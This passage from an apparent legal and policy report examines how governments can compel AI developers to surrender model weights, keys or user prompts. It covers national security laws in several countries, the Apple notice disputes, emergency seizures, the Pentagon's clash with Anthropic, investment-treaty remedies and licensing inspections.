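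For an AI service, the equivalent weak point is the software inside the sealed part of the server. A host government would have to compel whoever writes and approves that software to release a version that keeps copies, and that version would have to pass the check the user's device makes before sending anything. Local engineers could not do this alone. If the developer approves its software only in its home country, the host's order would have to take effect there, whereas the home government could give the same order to a company on its own territory.

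## National security laws that require secret assistance

The Cologne court could order Tutanota to write new software because police were investigating a particular blackmailer. A government that wants such help without naming a suspect usually has to rely on national security law.

An ordinary warrant is for evidence of a crime, but national security laws may allow orders for anything that a minister or an intelligence agency considers necessary to protect the country. A warrant mostly lets police take things, whereas these orders can require a company's staff to do work, such as removing encryption or keeping a system readable in case officials need it later. Revealing that an order exists is often an offence. Some countries have no independent review of these orders, and in others judges may hear part of the government's case without the company present.

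Democracies and authoritarian states both have laws that require secret assistance, such as Section 702 in the United States. The other laws that matter most to AI developers are those of China and of countries that host, or hope to host, large data centres.

### China's intelligence and data laws

Article 7 of the National People's Congress's *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask them for "necessary" help, and the Chinese verb for "ask" can mean "request" or "require". The legislature last amended the law in April 2018, and China Justice Observer's *National Intelligence Law of China* (2018) lists it as valid.

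Many Western governments and lawyers read Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law as an open-ended duty to help with intelligence work. The law doesn't define intelligence work, list the kinds of help or limit the duty to Chinese territory, and a company that objects has no clear way to challenge it in court. The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* points out that the law also doesn't name China's intelligence services, unlike comparable Western laws.

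The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun defended a narrower reading in a 2018 declaration for Huawei, the telecom equipment maker. On this reading, "in accordance with law" means that an agency needs a specific power from another statute before it can demand anything, and no statute lets it force an equipment maker to install secret access. Article 8 also requires intelligence work to respect the rights of individuals and organisations. The law sets penalties, including up to 15 days' detention, for obstructing intelligence work, but none for simply failing to help.

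Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording matters little if no court will hold the security agencies to it. His objection is hard to answer, but it also weakens the usual complaint about Article 7. If the Chinese government could already pressure companies without a statute, it gained little by passing one. There seems to be no public case of a company refusing a demand under Article 7, or of a court deciding how far the duty goes.

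Other Chinese statutes contain some of the specific powers needed under the narrower reading. Article 41 of the *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), as published by China Daily, requires telecom and internet companies to give "necessary support and assistance" when state security agencies investigate espionage. The 2015 Counterterrorism Law requires these companies to provide technical interfaces and decryption in terrorism cases.

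China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, applies most clearly to model weights, because it defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form. Under Article 35, police and state security agencies can collect data to protect national security or investigate crimes, after "strict approval procedures", and organisations and individuals must cooperate. The article does not require a judge's approval. Article 36 forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or police force without official permission.

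A company that refuses to cooperate under Article 35 risks a fine of up to 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. A company that answers a foreign court's request without permission can be fined up to 5 million yuan and lose its licence. A large AI developer could easily pay either fine and would have more reason to worry about its staff and its business in China.

### Britain's notices and warrants

Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the British Home Secretary can issue a technical capability notice, which orders a telecommunications operator to maintain the ability to help with future warrants. This is separate from the power to obtain the data itself. The notice can require the operator to remove encryption that it has applied. The Act defines operators broadly enough to include cloud companies and probably chatbot providers, and a notice can go to a company abroad.

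Before giving a notice, the Home Secretary must consult the company and consider the cost, the technical feasibility and the number of users. A judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, then reviews whether the notice is necessary and proportionate. The company can refer the notice back to the Home Secretary for review, and the Home Secretary must consult a technical board and a judicial commissioner before confirming it. The company doesn't have to comply during the review, but it must not make changes that would reduce its ability to help. An AI developer that asked for a review and then moved its encryption keys out of Britain might therefore break the law.

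Section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, as in force in August 2026, forbids the company and its employees from revealing a notice to anyone without the Home Secretary's permission. A notice lapses after two years unless the government renews it or adds new requirements. The government can also give operators in the United Kingdom a national security notice, which requires them to take whatever steps the government considers necessary for national security. It cannot use such a notice mainly to avoid getting a warrant.

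A British intelligence agency could obtain a weights file under an equipment interference warrant, which authorises hacking. Under Part 5 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the warrant can be for communications, data about equipment or "any other information", and it can cover all the equipment in a particular location. That wording includes weights on a server in London. A minister must consider the warrant necessary for national security, to fight serious crime, or for economic well-being where that is also relevant to national security. A judicial commissioner must approve it in advance, except in urgent cases. The agency can also serve a copy of the warrant on an operator, which must then take every reasonably practicable step to help, so the agency need not do any hacking itself.

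British courts can enforce that duty to help only against someone in the United Kingdom. Capability notices that support hacking warrants have the same limit, but the government can enforce notices abroad if they support interception or the collection of data about communications. A British order to developers in California would therefore be easier to enforce if it demanded readable prompts than if it demanded weights. Courts could enforce the duty against engineers in London, who would commit an offence if they revealed the warrant. They could consult a lawyer but would generally need permission to tell head office.

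If officials lawfully obtain encrypted weights, they can use the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* to serve a notice demanding the decrypted file or, in special circumstances, the key. When several people at a company hold the key, the notice should normally go to a director or manager. Officials can serve it on a more junior employee if they cannot practicably reach anyone senior, or if telling the company would defeat the notice's purpose. Refusing carries up to two years in prison, or five in national security cases, according to Open Rights Group's *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000/Part III*.

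### Australia's ban on systemic weaknesses

Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 covers almost any company that offers an online service to people in Australia. Police and intelligence agencies can ask a company for voluntary help or order it to use capabilities it already has. The Attorney-General, with the approval of the communications minister, can order a company to build new capabilities.

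The main limit on these orders is that they may not make a company create a "systemic weakness", meaning one that affects a whole class of technology. The ban covers building a new ability to decrypt and making encryption less effective for everyone. An agency may still ask for a weakness aimed at one person's device or account, as long as it doesn't endanger other people's data. Critics have complained since 2018 that it is unclear what counts as a class of technology.

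For an AI service, an order to remove confidential computing from a whole cloud region would almost certainly break the ban, but an order to copy one customer's prompts might not. The ban may not protect a developer's weights, since copying a file leaves no weakness in the product. Another limit is more useful to the developer because it stops agencies from using these orders to do something that would normally require a warrant. If police have a search warrant, however, they can ask a magistrate to order an employee who knows how to access a computer to help them, and refusing can mean up to ten years in prison.

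### India's decryption power

Section 69 of India's Information Technology Act lets the central and state governments order the interception, monitoring or decryption of any information in any computer. The grounds include defence, public order, friendly relations with other countries and the investigation of any offence. Online companies and anyone in charge of the computer must provide access, technical help and stored information, or face up to seven years in prison.

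A senior official normally approves each order, and a committee of other senior officials reviews it afterwards. No judge takes part unless someone sues, which few people can do because the order is secret. The 2009 implementing rules limit decryption to information that the company encrypted or whose key it controls. The wording easily covers weights, since they are information stored in a computer, and it covers keys if the local company has them.

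India's Telecommunications Act of 2023 adds a power to demand messages "in intelligible format" in a public emergency or for public safety. Because the power concerns messages, it might apply to prompts but is a poor fit for weights. Whether the Act covers online services is unsettled, although the minister responsible said in 2023 that it did not.

### The Gulf states and Malaysia

Prosecutors in the United Arab Emirates have ordinary powers to seize evidence, including electronic records, but human rights organisations say the government has never officially published the 2003 law on its State Security agency. Lawyers therefore can't tell a developer what that agency may demand. The UAE's data protection law is of little help because it exempts government bodies and data held by the security services.

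Saudi Arabia's criminal procedure law lets prosecutors authorise monitoring of communications for renewable ten-day periods. No detailed public statute seems to set out what the Presidency of State Security, created in 2017, can require from companies. A Gulf government may not need a statute to obtain a company's help, as in the BlackBerry dispute.

Malaysia, which has attracted many data centres to the state of Johor, publishes more about its powers to compel assistance. Its Communications and Multimedia Act requires licensed companies to help the authorities protect national security, and lets a minister require them to build in an interception capability. Officers conducting a search under the Act are entitled to passwords and encryption codes. The public prosecutor, who is part of the government, can authorise interception without a judge. Under a 2012 security law, a senior police officer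 can start an interception without the prosecutor's approval in an urgent case.

| Country | Who must obey | Possible demands | Secrecy | Review | Penalty for refusing | Weights or keys held by a foreign developer's local staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Any organisation or Chinese citizen | "Necessary" support; data; decryption in terrorism cases | Duty to keep intelligence work secret | Approval inside the government | Fines; detention or prosecution for obstruction | Both, if an agency cites national security or a crime |
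| Britain | Telecommunications operators, broadly defined; holders of keys | Lasting ability to help; help with hacking warrants; decryption | Revealing a warrant is a crime; revealing a notice breaches a legal duty | Judicial commissioner first; tribunal later, partly in secret | Court order to comply; up to 5 years in prison for withholding keys | Both: weights by warrant, keys by notice |
| Australia | Most online services with Australian users; people who can open a computer | Technical help, except systemic weaknesses | Up to 5 years in prison for disclosure | No judge approves a notice first; a retired judge and a technical expert can assess a capability notice | About A$10 million for companies when the law passed, now more; prison for individuals who defy a magistrate | Both, but probably only with a warrant |
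| India | Online companies; anyone in charge of a computer | Interception, decryption, stored information | Strict duty of confidentiality | Committee of officials; courts if someone sues | Up to 7 years in prison | Both, on a plain reading |
| UAE | Holders of evidence; otherwise unclear | Evidence; otherwise unclear | Unclear | Unclear for state security | Unclear for state security | Probably both in a criminal case; unknown for state security |
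| Saudi Arabia | Holders of evidence; otherwise unclear | Evidence, monitoring; otherwise unclear | Unclear | Prosecutors approve monitoring | Unclear for state security | Probably both in a criminal case; unknown for state security |
| Malaysia | Licensed companies; people at a site under search | Assistance, interception capability, passwords and encryption codes | Official secrets law may apply | Public prosecutor for interception; magistrates for most searches | Fines and prison | Keys during a lawful search; weights if they are evidence |

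The last column shows what the wording of each law seems to allow, not what these governments are known to have done. A court might find it disproportionate to take a company's most valuable asset when nobody suspects the company of wrongdoing, and British and Australian officials have to consider proportionality before they act.

### How Apple moved Chinese users' keys to China

Apple's experience in China shows that a government can gain access to data by changing who runs a service. China's Cybersecurity Law took effect in June 2017 and requires some companies to store Chinese users' data in the country. That July, Apple announced a data centre in Guizhou province with GCBD, a company owned by the provincial government. On 28 February 2018, Apple handed iCloud, its online storage service, over to GCBD for users in mainland China. It also began storing the encryption keys for those users'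 accounts in China.

Apple had previously kept those keys in the United States, so Chinese police who wanted the contents of an account had to go through the American legal system, Reuters reported. After the move, they could use Chinese law. Apple said that it still controlled the keys and had created no back door.

The New York Times reported in 2021 that the keys were in the same Chinese data centres as the data and that employees of the state-owned partner managed the machines. American law restricts what Apple can give to foreign police, but Apple had also made GCBD the legal owner of the data, so the Chinese authorities could send their demands to GCBD instead. Apple told the newspaper that it had never compromised the security of its users or their data.

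According to the same investigation, Apple gave the Chinese authorities no iCloud account contents in the three years before the Cybersecurity Law and challenged 42 requests. In the following three years, it provided contents in nine cases and challenged three requests. Nine cases is few for a service with so many users, but the count may leave out demands that went only to GCBD.

GCBD now operates as AIPO Cloud (Guizhou) Technology, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). Apple's support pages do not make clear whether AIPO Cloud's customers can use Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys to most iCloud data on the user's devices. An AI developer that entered a market through a local partner could lose control of its inference logs in the same way, and could lose the weights too if the partner held the keys to them.

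### Britain's notice to Apple

Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud setting, was also at the centre of Apple's dispute with Britain. Under iCloud's standard settings, Apple holds the encryption keys and can comply with a warrant. When a user turns on Advanced Data Protection, Apple can no longer read the user's backups, photos or notes, but it still has the keys to email, contacts and calendars.

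In January 2025, according to press reports, the Home Secretary gave Apple a technical capability notice. The Washington Post revealed the notice on 7 February and described it as covering Apple users worldwide. A later court filing also described worldwide access, according to the timeline in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. Two weeks after the Post's article, Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain and said existing users would eventually have to turn it off.

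The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* concludes that Apple effectively complied by withdrawing the feature. That seems right for British users, whose keys Apple would hold again. But if the notice applied worldwide, withdrawing the feature in Britain would not have been enough, because Apple kept offering it everywhere else.

The American government objected strongly to Britain's demand. President Trump compared it to something one hears about in China, and Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review. On 19 August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. In October the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a second notice in September, covering only British users, and that the American government was no longer pressing it to back down. American pressure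 seems to have protected Americans but not British users.

Apple had meanwhile brought a claim to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about British surveillance. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in Singh and Johnson's *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025). The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty then pursued their own claim with two individuals. According to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, the tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim shortly after the reports of the second notice, following what the tribunal called a "change of circumstances". Apple brought a new claim in July 2026.

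On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a notice. Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, describe this as the first time a British court or tribunal has publicly confirmed a specific surveillance order without the government's consent. The government had argued that confirming the notice would damage national security, and that ministers and officials had never confirmed or denied it. But newspapers had repeatedly quoted government sources, and the tribunal inferred that the government had authorised the briefings. According to Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026), the Home Office said it had investigated and found no source, but gave no details.

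The notice's contents are still secret, and the tribunal has not decided whether it is lawful. The two sides are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027, according to the judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026). The campaign groups and Apple will probably each be absent from part of it. As of 21 November, new users in Britain still couldn't turn on the feature, and Apple had set no deadline for existing users to turn it off.

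The British government defends the power by arguing that judges can authorise searches of homes and cars, and that online data should be no different. In *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, Martin (2026) reports that a government spokesperson said the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its existing ability to help the police, and that the government never has direct access to a company's systems. This is a fair description of a law that separates capability from access. But Apple can maintain this ability only by keeping keys that Advanced Data Protection was designed to remove from its control.

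An AI company that offered confidential computing to British customers could receive a similar notice and might have to keep a way to read their prompts or withdraw the protection in Britain. The public might never learn why, as the Apple case became known only through leaks. Even Apple, with its large legal department and allies in Washington, had to ask permission to discuss the matter with its own government. According to a letter from two members of Congress that Carmichael and colleagues quote, Britain let Apple brief the vice president and the attorney general but not Congress.

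### Anthropic's ownership rule

AI developers also have to consider the laws that apply to their customers. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in countries where it does not sell its products, such as China. The rule applies wherever a company operates, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese technology group would lose access even if all its staff and servers were in Singapore.

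Anthropic's main argument for the rule was that companies under such control can be legally required to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that these requirements are hard to resist wherever the companies operate. It also worried that these companies would use its models to build competing ones through distillation. Customers never receive the model weights, so the rule limits what someone could learn or build by using the models.

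Ownership is a crude measure of who can compel a company. A company passes the test if a Chinese group holds a 49% stake, even though that group may choose its managers, while a Chinese group's subsidiary fails even if the parent has no access to its systems. An American company with engineers in Shanghai also passes, although Article 7 applies to those engineers directly. The rule also does not depend on the location of the data centre, although Microsoft has served Anthropic's models from the UAE.

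In Anthropic's defence, it can look up a company's shareholders, but a more precise test would depend on facts it can't easily check, such as who has passwords or whose relatives live within reach of the police. Asking the customer wouldn't help much, since a company under a secret order may be forbidden to admit it. Ownership also matters because a majority owner can replace managers who refuse to cooperate.

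A foreign ministry could apply the same reasoning to Anthropic, which obeyed an order from its own government in June 2026. A ministry that judged suppliers by ownership would have to exclude every American developer, even those that had never received such an order.

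## Emergency powers and the seizure of facilities

Laws on secret assistance let a government give a company orders but leave the company in charge of its own business. In a war, a coup or a supply crisis, a government may go further and take over the machines, the company or both.

### Four kinds of emergency power

Requisition gives the state temporary possession of property, usually for a fee. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations that requisition or confiscate property "with or without compensation", though Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days and they lapse after 30. Temporary state administration puts a manager chosen by the state in charge of the company, while the owner keeps legal title. Nationalisation transfers ownership permanently. An order to keep operating leaves the owner and manager in place, but the company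 may no longer stop the service or choose whom to serve first.

| Power | Machines | Staff | Company's decisions | Continued service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requisition of a building and its contents | Yes | Not without another legal power | No | Only if the state finds people who can run the machines |
| Temporary administration of the local company | Those the company controls | Yes, as their employer | Yes, but not the foreign parent's | Until the parent withdraws its support |
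| Nationalisation of the local company | Those the company owns | Those who stay | Yes, but not the foreign parent's | Until the parent withdraws its support |
| Order to keep operating | No | They go on working for the company | Only those the order covers | Yes, while the company obeys |

A government that requisitions only the building gets encrypted disks and a large number of chips. The chips are valuable in themselves, because the government could wipe them and run a published model. The servers' memory also holds the decrypted weights of the closed model until the servers are switched off, but reading the weights takes an administrator's login or considerable skill.

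Control of the local company is more useful, because a state-appointed manager becomes the engineers' employer and takes over the company's passwords, supplier contracts and accounts on the parent's internal systems. The manager could have an engineer request a key from head office through the usual process before anyone there had heard about the takeover. However, the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a nationalised AI developer could lose its best researchers and fall behind, and predicts that governments will first try reporting duties, release controls and priority access. A foreign data centre has few researchers to lose, so this risk deters a host government less than it deters a home government.

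### Egypt and Myanmar

On 28 January 2011, three days into mass protests, the Egyptian government ordered mobile operators to suspend service in selected areas. Vodafone said Egyptian law gave the authorities this right. It also said the authorities could have shut down the network themselves, and that restoring service would then have taken much longer. Voice calls returned the next day and internet access on 2 February.

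The government also used emergency provisions of the telecoms law to make Vodafone and two competitors send customers pro-government text messages, one of which gave the time and place of a rally. Vodafone protested that this was unacceptable, but said it had no say over the content. In May 2011 an Egyptian court fined the deposed president, Hosni Mubarak, and two of his former ministers over the shutdown. A higher court cancelled the fines in 2018.

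Egypt controlled what customers received without seizing anything. A host government could do something similar to an AI service by ordering the operator to add text to the instructions that a model receives with every request. This would change the model's answers without anyone needing to access or alter the weights.

Soldiers carrying rifles and wire cutters entered Myanmar's data centres before dawn on 1 February 2021, according to The New York Times. They ordered technicians at gunpoint to switch off the internet, and cut some cables without knowing what they were for. Service began to recover the same day, and the regime then controlled the operators through written directives. In June it told senior telecom executives not to leave the country without permission.

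The raid is evidence that a government can get into a data centre quickly. There is no sign that the soldiers copied any data, so the raid does not show that a government can also extract anything useful. The regime probably gained more from the later pressure on companies and their staff, which helped drive Telenor out.

### Russia's temporary managers

In April 2023 President Vladimir Putin signed a decree that allows "temporary management" of foreign-owned assets in retaliation for measures against Russian property abroad. The state property agency, Rosimushchestvo, gets the owner's powers except the power to sell. The decree first covered the Russian power businesses of Finland's Fortum and Germany's Uniper. Fortum's subsidiary got a new chief executive, and Fortum wrote off €1.7 billion. In July Putin added the Russian businesses of the French food company Danone and the Danish brewer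 Carlsberg. Both companies had sold those businesses to Russian buyers by the end of 2024.

Carlsberg's case is the closest to a dispute over weights, because it was partly about intellectual property. In October 2023 Carlsberg cancelled the licences that let Baltika, its Russian subsidiary, make Carlsberg's international brands. The next month Russian police arrested two Baltika executives in a fraud case about the transfer of brand rights to Carlsberg. Carlsberg said the authorities were targeting innocent employees to justify the takeover. If an AI developer withdrew a model from a seized subsidiary, its local managers could face the same kind of charge.

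### The Dutch order over Nexperia

Emergency takeovers also happen in countries with independent courts. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of basic chips for cars and household electronics, belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, intervened in Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, which no Dutch minister had used since 1952. Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese-owned Nexperia* (2025) describes the act as old legislation meant for national emergencies.

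Karremans accused Nexperia's chief executive of improperly moving assets, money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity. The order let the minister block or reverse company decisions while normal production continued, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). It did not seize the factories. A Dutch court went further in a separate case that some of Nexperia's board members had brought. It suspended the chief executive, appointed a director with the deciding vote and put all but one of the shares in the hands of a trustee. In *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), the Government of the Netherlands denied any part in that decision.

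China responded by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers feared a shortage. On 19 November 2025 Karremans suspended his order, citing constructive talks and Chinese steps to restore supply. Taylor Wessing (2025) suggests that pressure from the car industry may also have influenced the decision. Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention* explains that Nexperia still has to tell the minister about certain transfers.

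A year later, according to the court-appointed officials, Wingtech and local managers had separated the Chinese subsidiaries from the rest of the group (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026). On 11 November 2026 the Dutch court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business, under threat of fines that Wingtech put at up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling has no legal effect in China, where it has brought its own lawsuits.

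The Dutch authorities kept the headquarters and lost the Chinese factory, because each side could enforce its orders only on its own territory. If an AI company split in a similar way, each half could have a complete copy of the model, whereas half of a chip maker has to find replacements for the other half's factories.

### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

Home governments have emergency powers too, though courts sometimes limit them. In April 1952 President Harry Truman seized most American steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled two months later that he had no authority to do so. The Defense Production Act of 1950 included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. The Act still lets the president make companies accept certain government contracts and fill them before other orders. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production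 Act*, criticises presidents of both parties for turning a law written for wartime into a general tool of economic policy.

In February 2026 the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, threatened to use the Defense Production Act on Anthropic. The department wanted to use the company's model, Claude, for "all lawful uses". Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its contractual restrictions but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. At a meeting on 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or he might invoke the Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

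It is unclear whether the Act would have allowed this. The rules on priority orders let a company turn down an order for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that an unrestricted Claude was a different product, and the government could have argued that it was the same product under a different contract.

Anthropic refused, and Hegseth chose the designation. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from dealing with the company. Hegseth also announced that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time. Together, these statements came close to ordering Anthropic to keep operating, but they were made in social media posts that cited no statute for such an order.

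A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains that the outcome in court is mixed because the department relied on two statutes. On 27 August 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the designation under one of the statutes was illegal. The court noted that invoking the Defense Production Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, not as a threat to it. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the other statute, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit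 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, but it had not decided by 20 November. The government never invoked the Defense Production Act, so no court has ruled on whether the government can use it to force a developer to change its terms.

Copies of Claude were already running on the department's systems, so it did not need to demand the weights. According to undisputed evidence in the district court's order, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model deployed there, and it cannot see the department's prompts or enforce its own usage policy by technical means. A developer that installed a model for a foreign ministry on the same terms could not shut it down if the ministry broke the contract.

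### A seizure, hour by hour

Suppose an American developer rents servers from an American cloud company's subsidiary in a fictional country. The disks are encrypted, the running servers hold decrypted weights in memory, and the developer's head office can erase its model remotely. The government then issues an emergency decree that forbids anyone to remove, disable or destroy equipment or data at the site, and requires staff to assist.

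| Time | Event | Could the developer still cut off or erase the model? | Would that be a crime in the host country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00, the day before | The cabinet approves the decree in secret | Yes, but it has no reason to | Probably not, unless an earlier order or licence protects the data |
| 04:00 | The decree takes effect; soldiers enter and take the staff's phones | Yes, but head office knows nothing yet | Yes, though a prosecutor might have to prove knowledge of the decree |
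| 04:20 | Door alarms reach head office | Yes, within minutes | Yes, and ignorance becomes harder to plead |
| 05:00 | Soldiers cut the outside cables | Not by remote command; a timer set earlier might still work | Unclear, if the developer set the timer before the decree |
| 05:30 | Government technicians arrive and keep the power on | Only someone inside could, by switching off the servers | Yes |
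| 08:00 | A state manager takes over the subsidiary and tells its engineers to log in | No; the engineers can only refuse | Yes, refusing would itself break the decree |
| 10:00 | The engineers reach the decrypted weights and copy them | No | The question no longer arises |
| 04:00, the next day | The government reconnects the site and asks for normal service | It can withhold updates and protect its other sites, but cannot recall the copy | Perhaps, if the government also orders it to keep operating |

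At one gigabyte per second, the copying at 10:00 would take about 17 minutes for a terabyte of weights. Getting access to the servers' memory is the difficult part, so a developer that had denied local engineers that access would be much safer at 08:00.

The developer's best chance to erase the model comes between 04:20 and 05:00, when it has some warning and still has a connection. A door alarm could also mean a burglar or a fault, but erasing the model on weak evidence does fairly little harm, since the developer has other copies and can send a new one within hours. Customers would lose service in the meantime, which could be serious if they included hospitals. Deleting inference logs is riskier because the site may hold the only copy, and a prosecutor could call the deletion destruction of evidence.

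Local police cannot arrest whoever gives the command at head office unless that person travels to the country or their own government extradites them. They can arrest the engineers on site, even those who had no part in it. The penalty also depends on the country. British emergency regulations cannot create an offence carrying more than three months in prison, whereas the Baltika executives faced fraud charges in Russia.

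A state-appointed manager may be a greater danger to the weights than soldiers. Soldiers would set off alarms, and if they cut the power, they would destroy the only readable copy in the building. A manager who arrived with an appointment letter and no soldiers would trigger no alarm, and the staff's logins would still work. Russia's decree put foreign companies under new managers in this way.

### What an investment treaty can recover

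A developer that loses a site may be able to claim compensation under an investment treaty, which lets a foreign investor take a state to international arbitration instead of relying on that state's courts. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout* (2026) cites a United Nations count of at least 2,608 investment agreements in force, but coverage has large gaps. The United States has no such treaty with the UAE or Saudi Arabia, so an American developer might have to claim through a subsidiary in a country that does, such as Britain for the UAE. Quinn Emanuel warns that a company must arrange its ownership this way before a dispute becomes foreseeable, or a tribunal may treat the arrangement as an abuse.

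Most investment treaties forbid expropriation without compensation. In a direct expropriation, the state takes the property itself. White & Case gives the example of a state seizing a foreign company's servers. In an indirect expropriation, the owner keeps the property but the state destroys its value. A tribunal found that Peru had done this to a Canadian mining company, Bear Creek, by revoking a decree its silver project depended on. A temporary seizure can also count as expropriation. Egypt had to compensate the British company Wena Hotels for two hotels that a state-owned company had seized and held for about a year.

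No tribunal seems to have decided whether model weights are a protected investment. Investment treaties often list intellectual property, and many add know-how or trade secrets, which describe unpublished weights well. But the investment normally has to be in the host country. A developer that owns a local subsidiary and a data centre can argue that the weights are part of that business. A developer that only rents servers from a cloud company may have no investment there, and any claim by the cloud company would be for its own losses.

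If officials copy the weights and leave the servers running, the developer loses only secrecy, and the state would argue that it took nothing. The developer's better argument is that a trade secret is valuable only while others don't have it. The US Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in 1984, in a case that the chemical company Monsanto brought over pesticide data, but a treaty tribunal need not follow that decision.

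The state may also rely on a security exception. Some treaties permit measures that are necessary for essential security, which a tribunal can assess, while others permit whatever the state *considers* necessary, which leaves the tribunal much less to review. The outcome can be hard to predict even on the same facts. After India cancelled a satellite spectrum contract with the company Devas, two groups of foreign investors brought claims under different treaties. One tribunal rejected India's security defence, but the other, as White & Case explain, attributed 60% of the decision to security and reduced the damages. Wingtech has given notice of a claim against the Netherlands over Nexperia, which could test how far a security defence protects an emergency order against a technology company.

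Treaty claims are also slow. India cancelled the Devas contract in 2011, and the tribunals did not set damages until 2020. Fortum began arbitration against Russia in 2024. A state that loses may still refuse to pay, but investors can pursue its assets abroad, so the prospect of an award may deter a government that cares about foreign investment.

Compensation is a better remedy for a seized building, which the owner can replace, than for seized weights. A tribunal would have to value the lost secrecy, which could be difficult because the developer might still be selling the model and struggle to prove which sales it had lost. By the time of an award, the state would have had years to use the copy or pass it on. A tribunal could in principle order the state to delete its copy, but the developer could not check that no others existed.

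## Licensing conditions and regulatory inspection

A government that seizes a data centre frightens other investors and may have to pay compensation. It can avoid both problems by making its demand a condition of a permission the company needs, such as a licence to sell an AI service or a permit to expand a site. The company can lawfully refuse such a condition, unlike an order, if it gives up the permission, but when the permission is essential, refusing means leaving the market.

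### Sunk investment and leverage

A company's ability to leave gives it the most bargaining power before it has built anything. Suppose, with invented figures, that a data centre costs $10 billion to build and will earn $20 billion over its life after running costs. Before construction, the company would reject any condition that cost it more than $10 billion, because it would expect a loss. Once the site is complete, leaving early would bring in only $3 billion from selling the equipment, so the company would accept a condition costing up to $17 billion. The host can therefore impose conditions costing up to $7 billion more after construction than before, even if it passes no new law.

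The economist Raymond Vernon described this pattern in 1971 for foreign mines and oil fields, whose owners got good terms before they invested and worse ones afterwards. AI sites are easier to move than mines, because much of their cost is in chips, which the owner can ship elsewhere if export rules allow. A developer that rents its machines can leave more easily than the company that owns them. But customers can make a country as hard to leave as buildings do, and RIM gave India access to BlackBerry messages to keep its customers there.

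Once a company has entered a market, regulators can compel it to meet conditions it could have avoided by staying out. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies only to developers that choose to do business in the EU, but a developer that refuses an inspection while selling there risks a fine based on its worldwide turnover.

### What a regulator might ask for

The table lists five kinds of access, starting with the one that exposes least.

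| Access | What officials can learn | What could leak | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Design, test results, safety procedures | Trade secrets and known weaknesses | Nobody can run the model from documents |
| Testing through an interface | How the model answers, perhaps with its safeguards off | Answers that help someone train an imitation | The developer can cap requests or cut off access |
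| Supervised inspection on the developer's premises | How the model works internally; how it changes with further training | Ways to get round the model's refusals | The weights stay on machines the developer controls |
| A copy in escrow | Nothing until the agent releases it | The whole model, if someone compels or hacks the agent | Depends on who holds the key, and where |
| A copy handed over | Everything the weights can reveal | The whole model | Only the government's promises and security |

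In escrow, an outside agent keeps a copy of the weights and releases it if an agreed event occurs, such as the developer's bankruptcy. This would suit a host that mainly fears losing the service, as Anthropic's foreign customers did in June 2026. But governments could compel the agent too. An agent in the host country would have to obey the host, and the developer's home government could forbid an agent in its own territory to release the copy when the host needed it.

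On paper, China's licensing rules for public chatbots are among the most demanding. The 2023 rules require a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion. During an inspection, a provider must explain its training data and algorithms and give officials the technical and data support they need. The officials must keep trade secrets confidential. The rules don't mention weights, but "support" is vague enough to include them.

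### What governments have seen of companies' source code

Source code is the text that programmers write and a computer translates into a working program. Software companies have guarded it for decades, and several governments have asked for it as a condition of sale.

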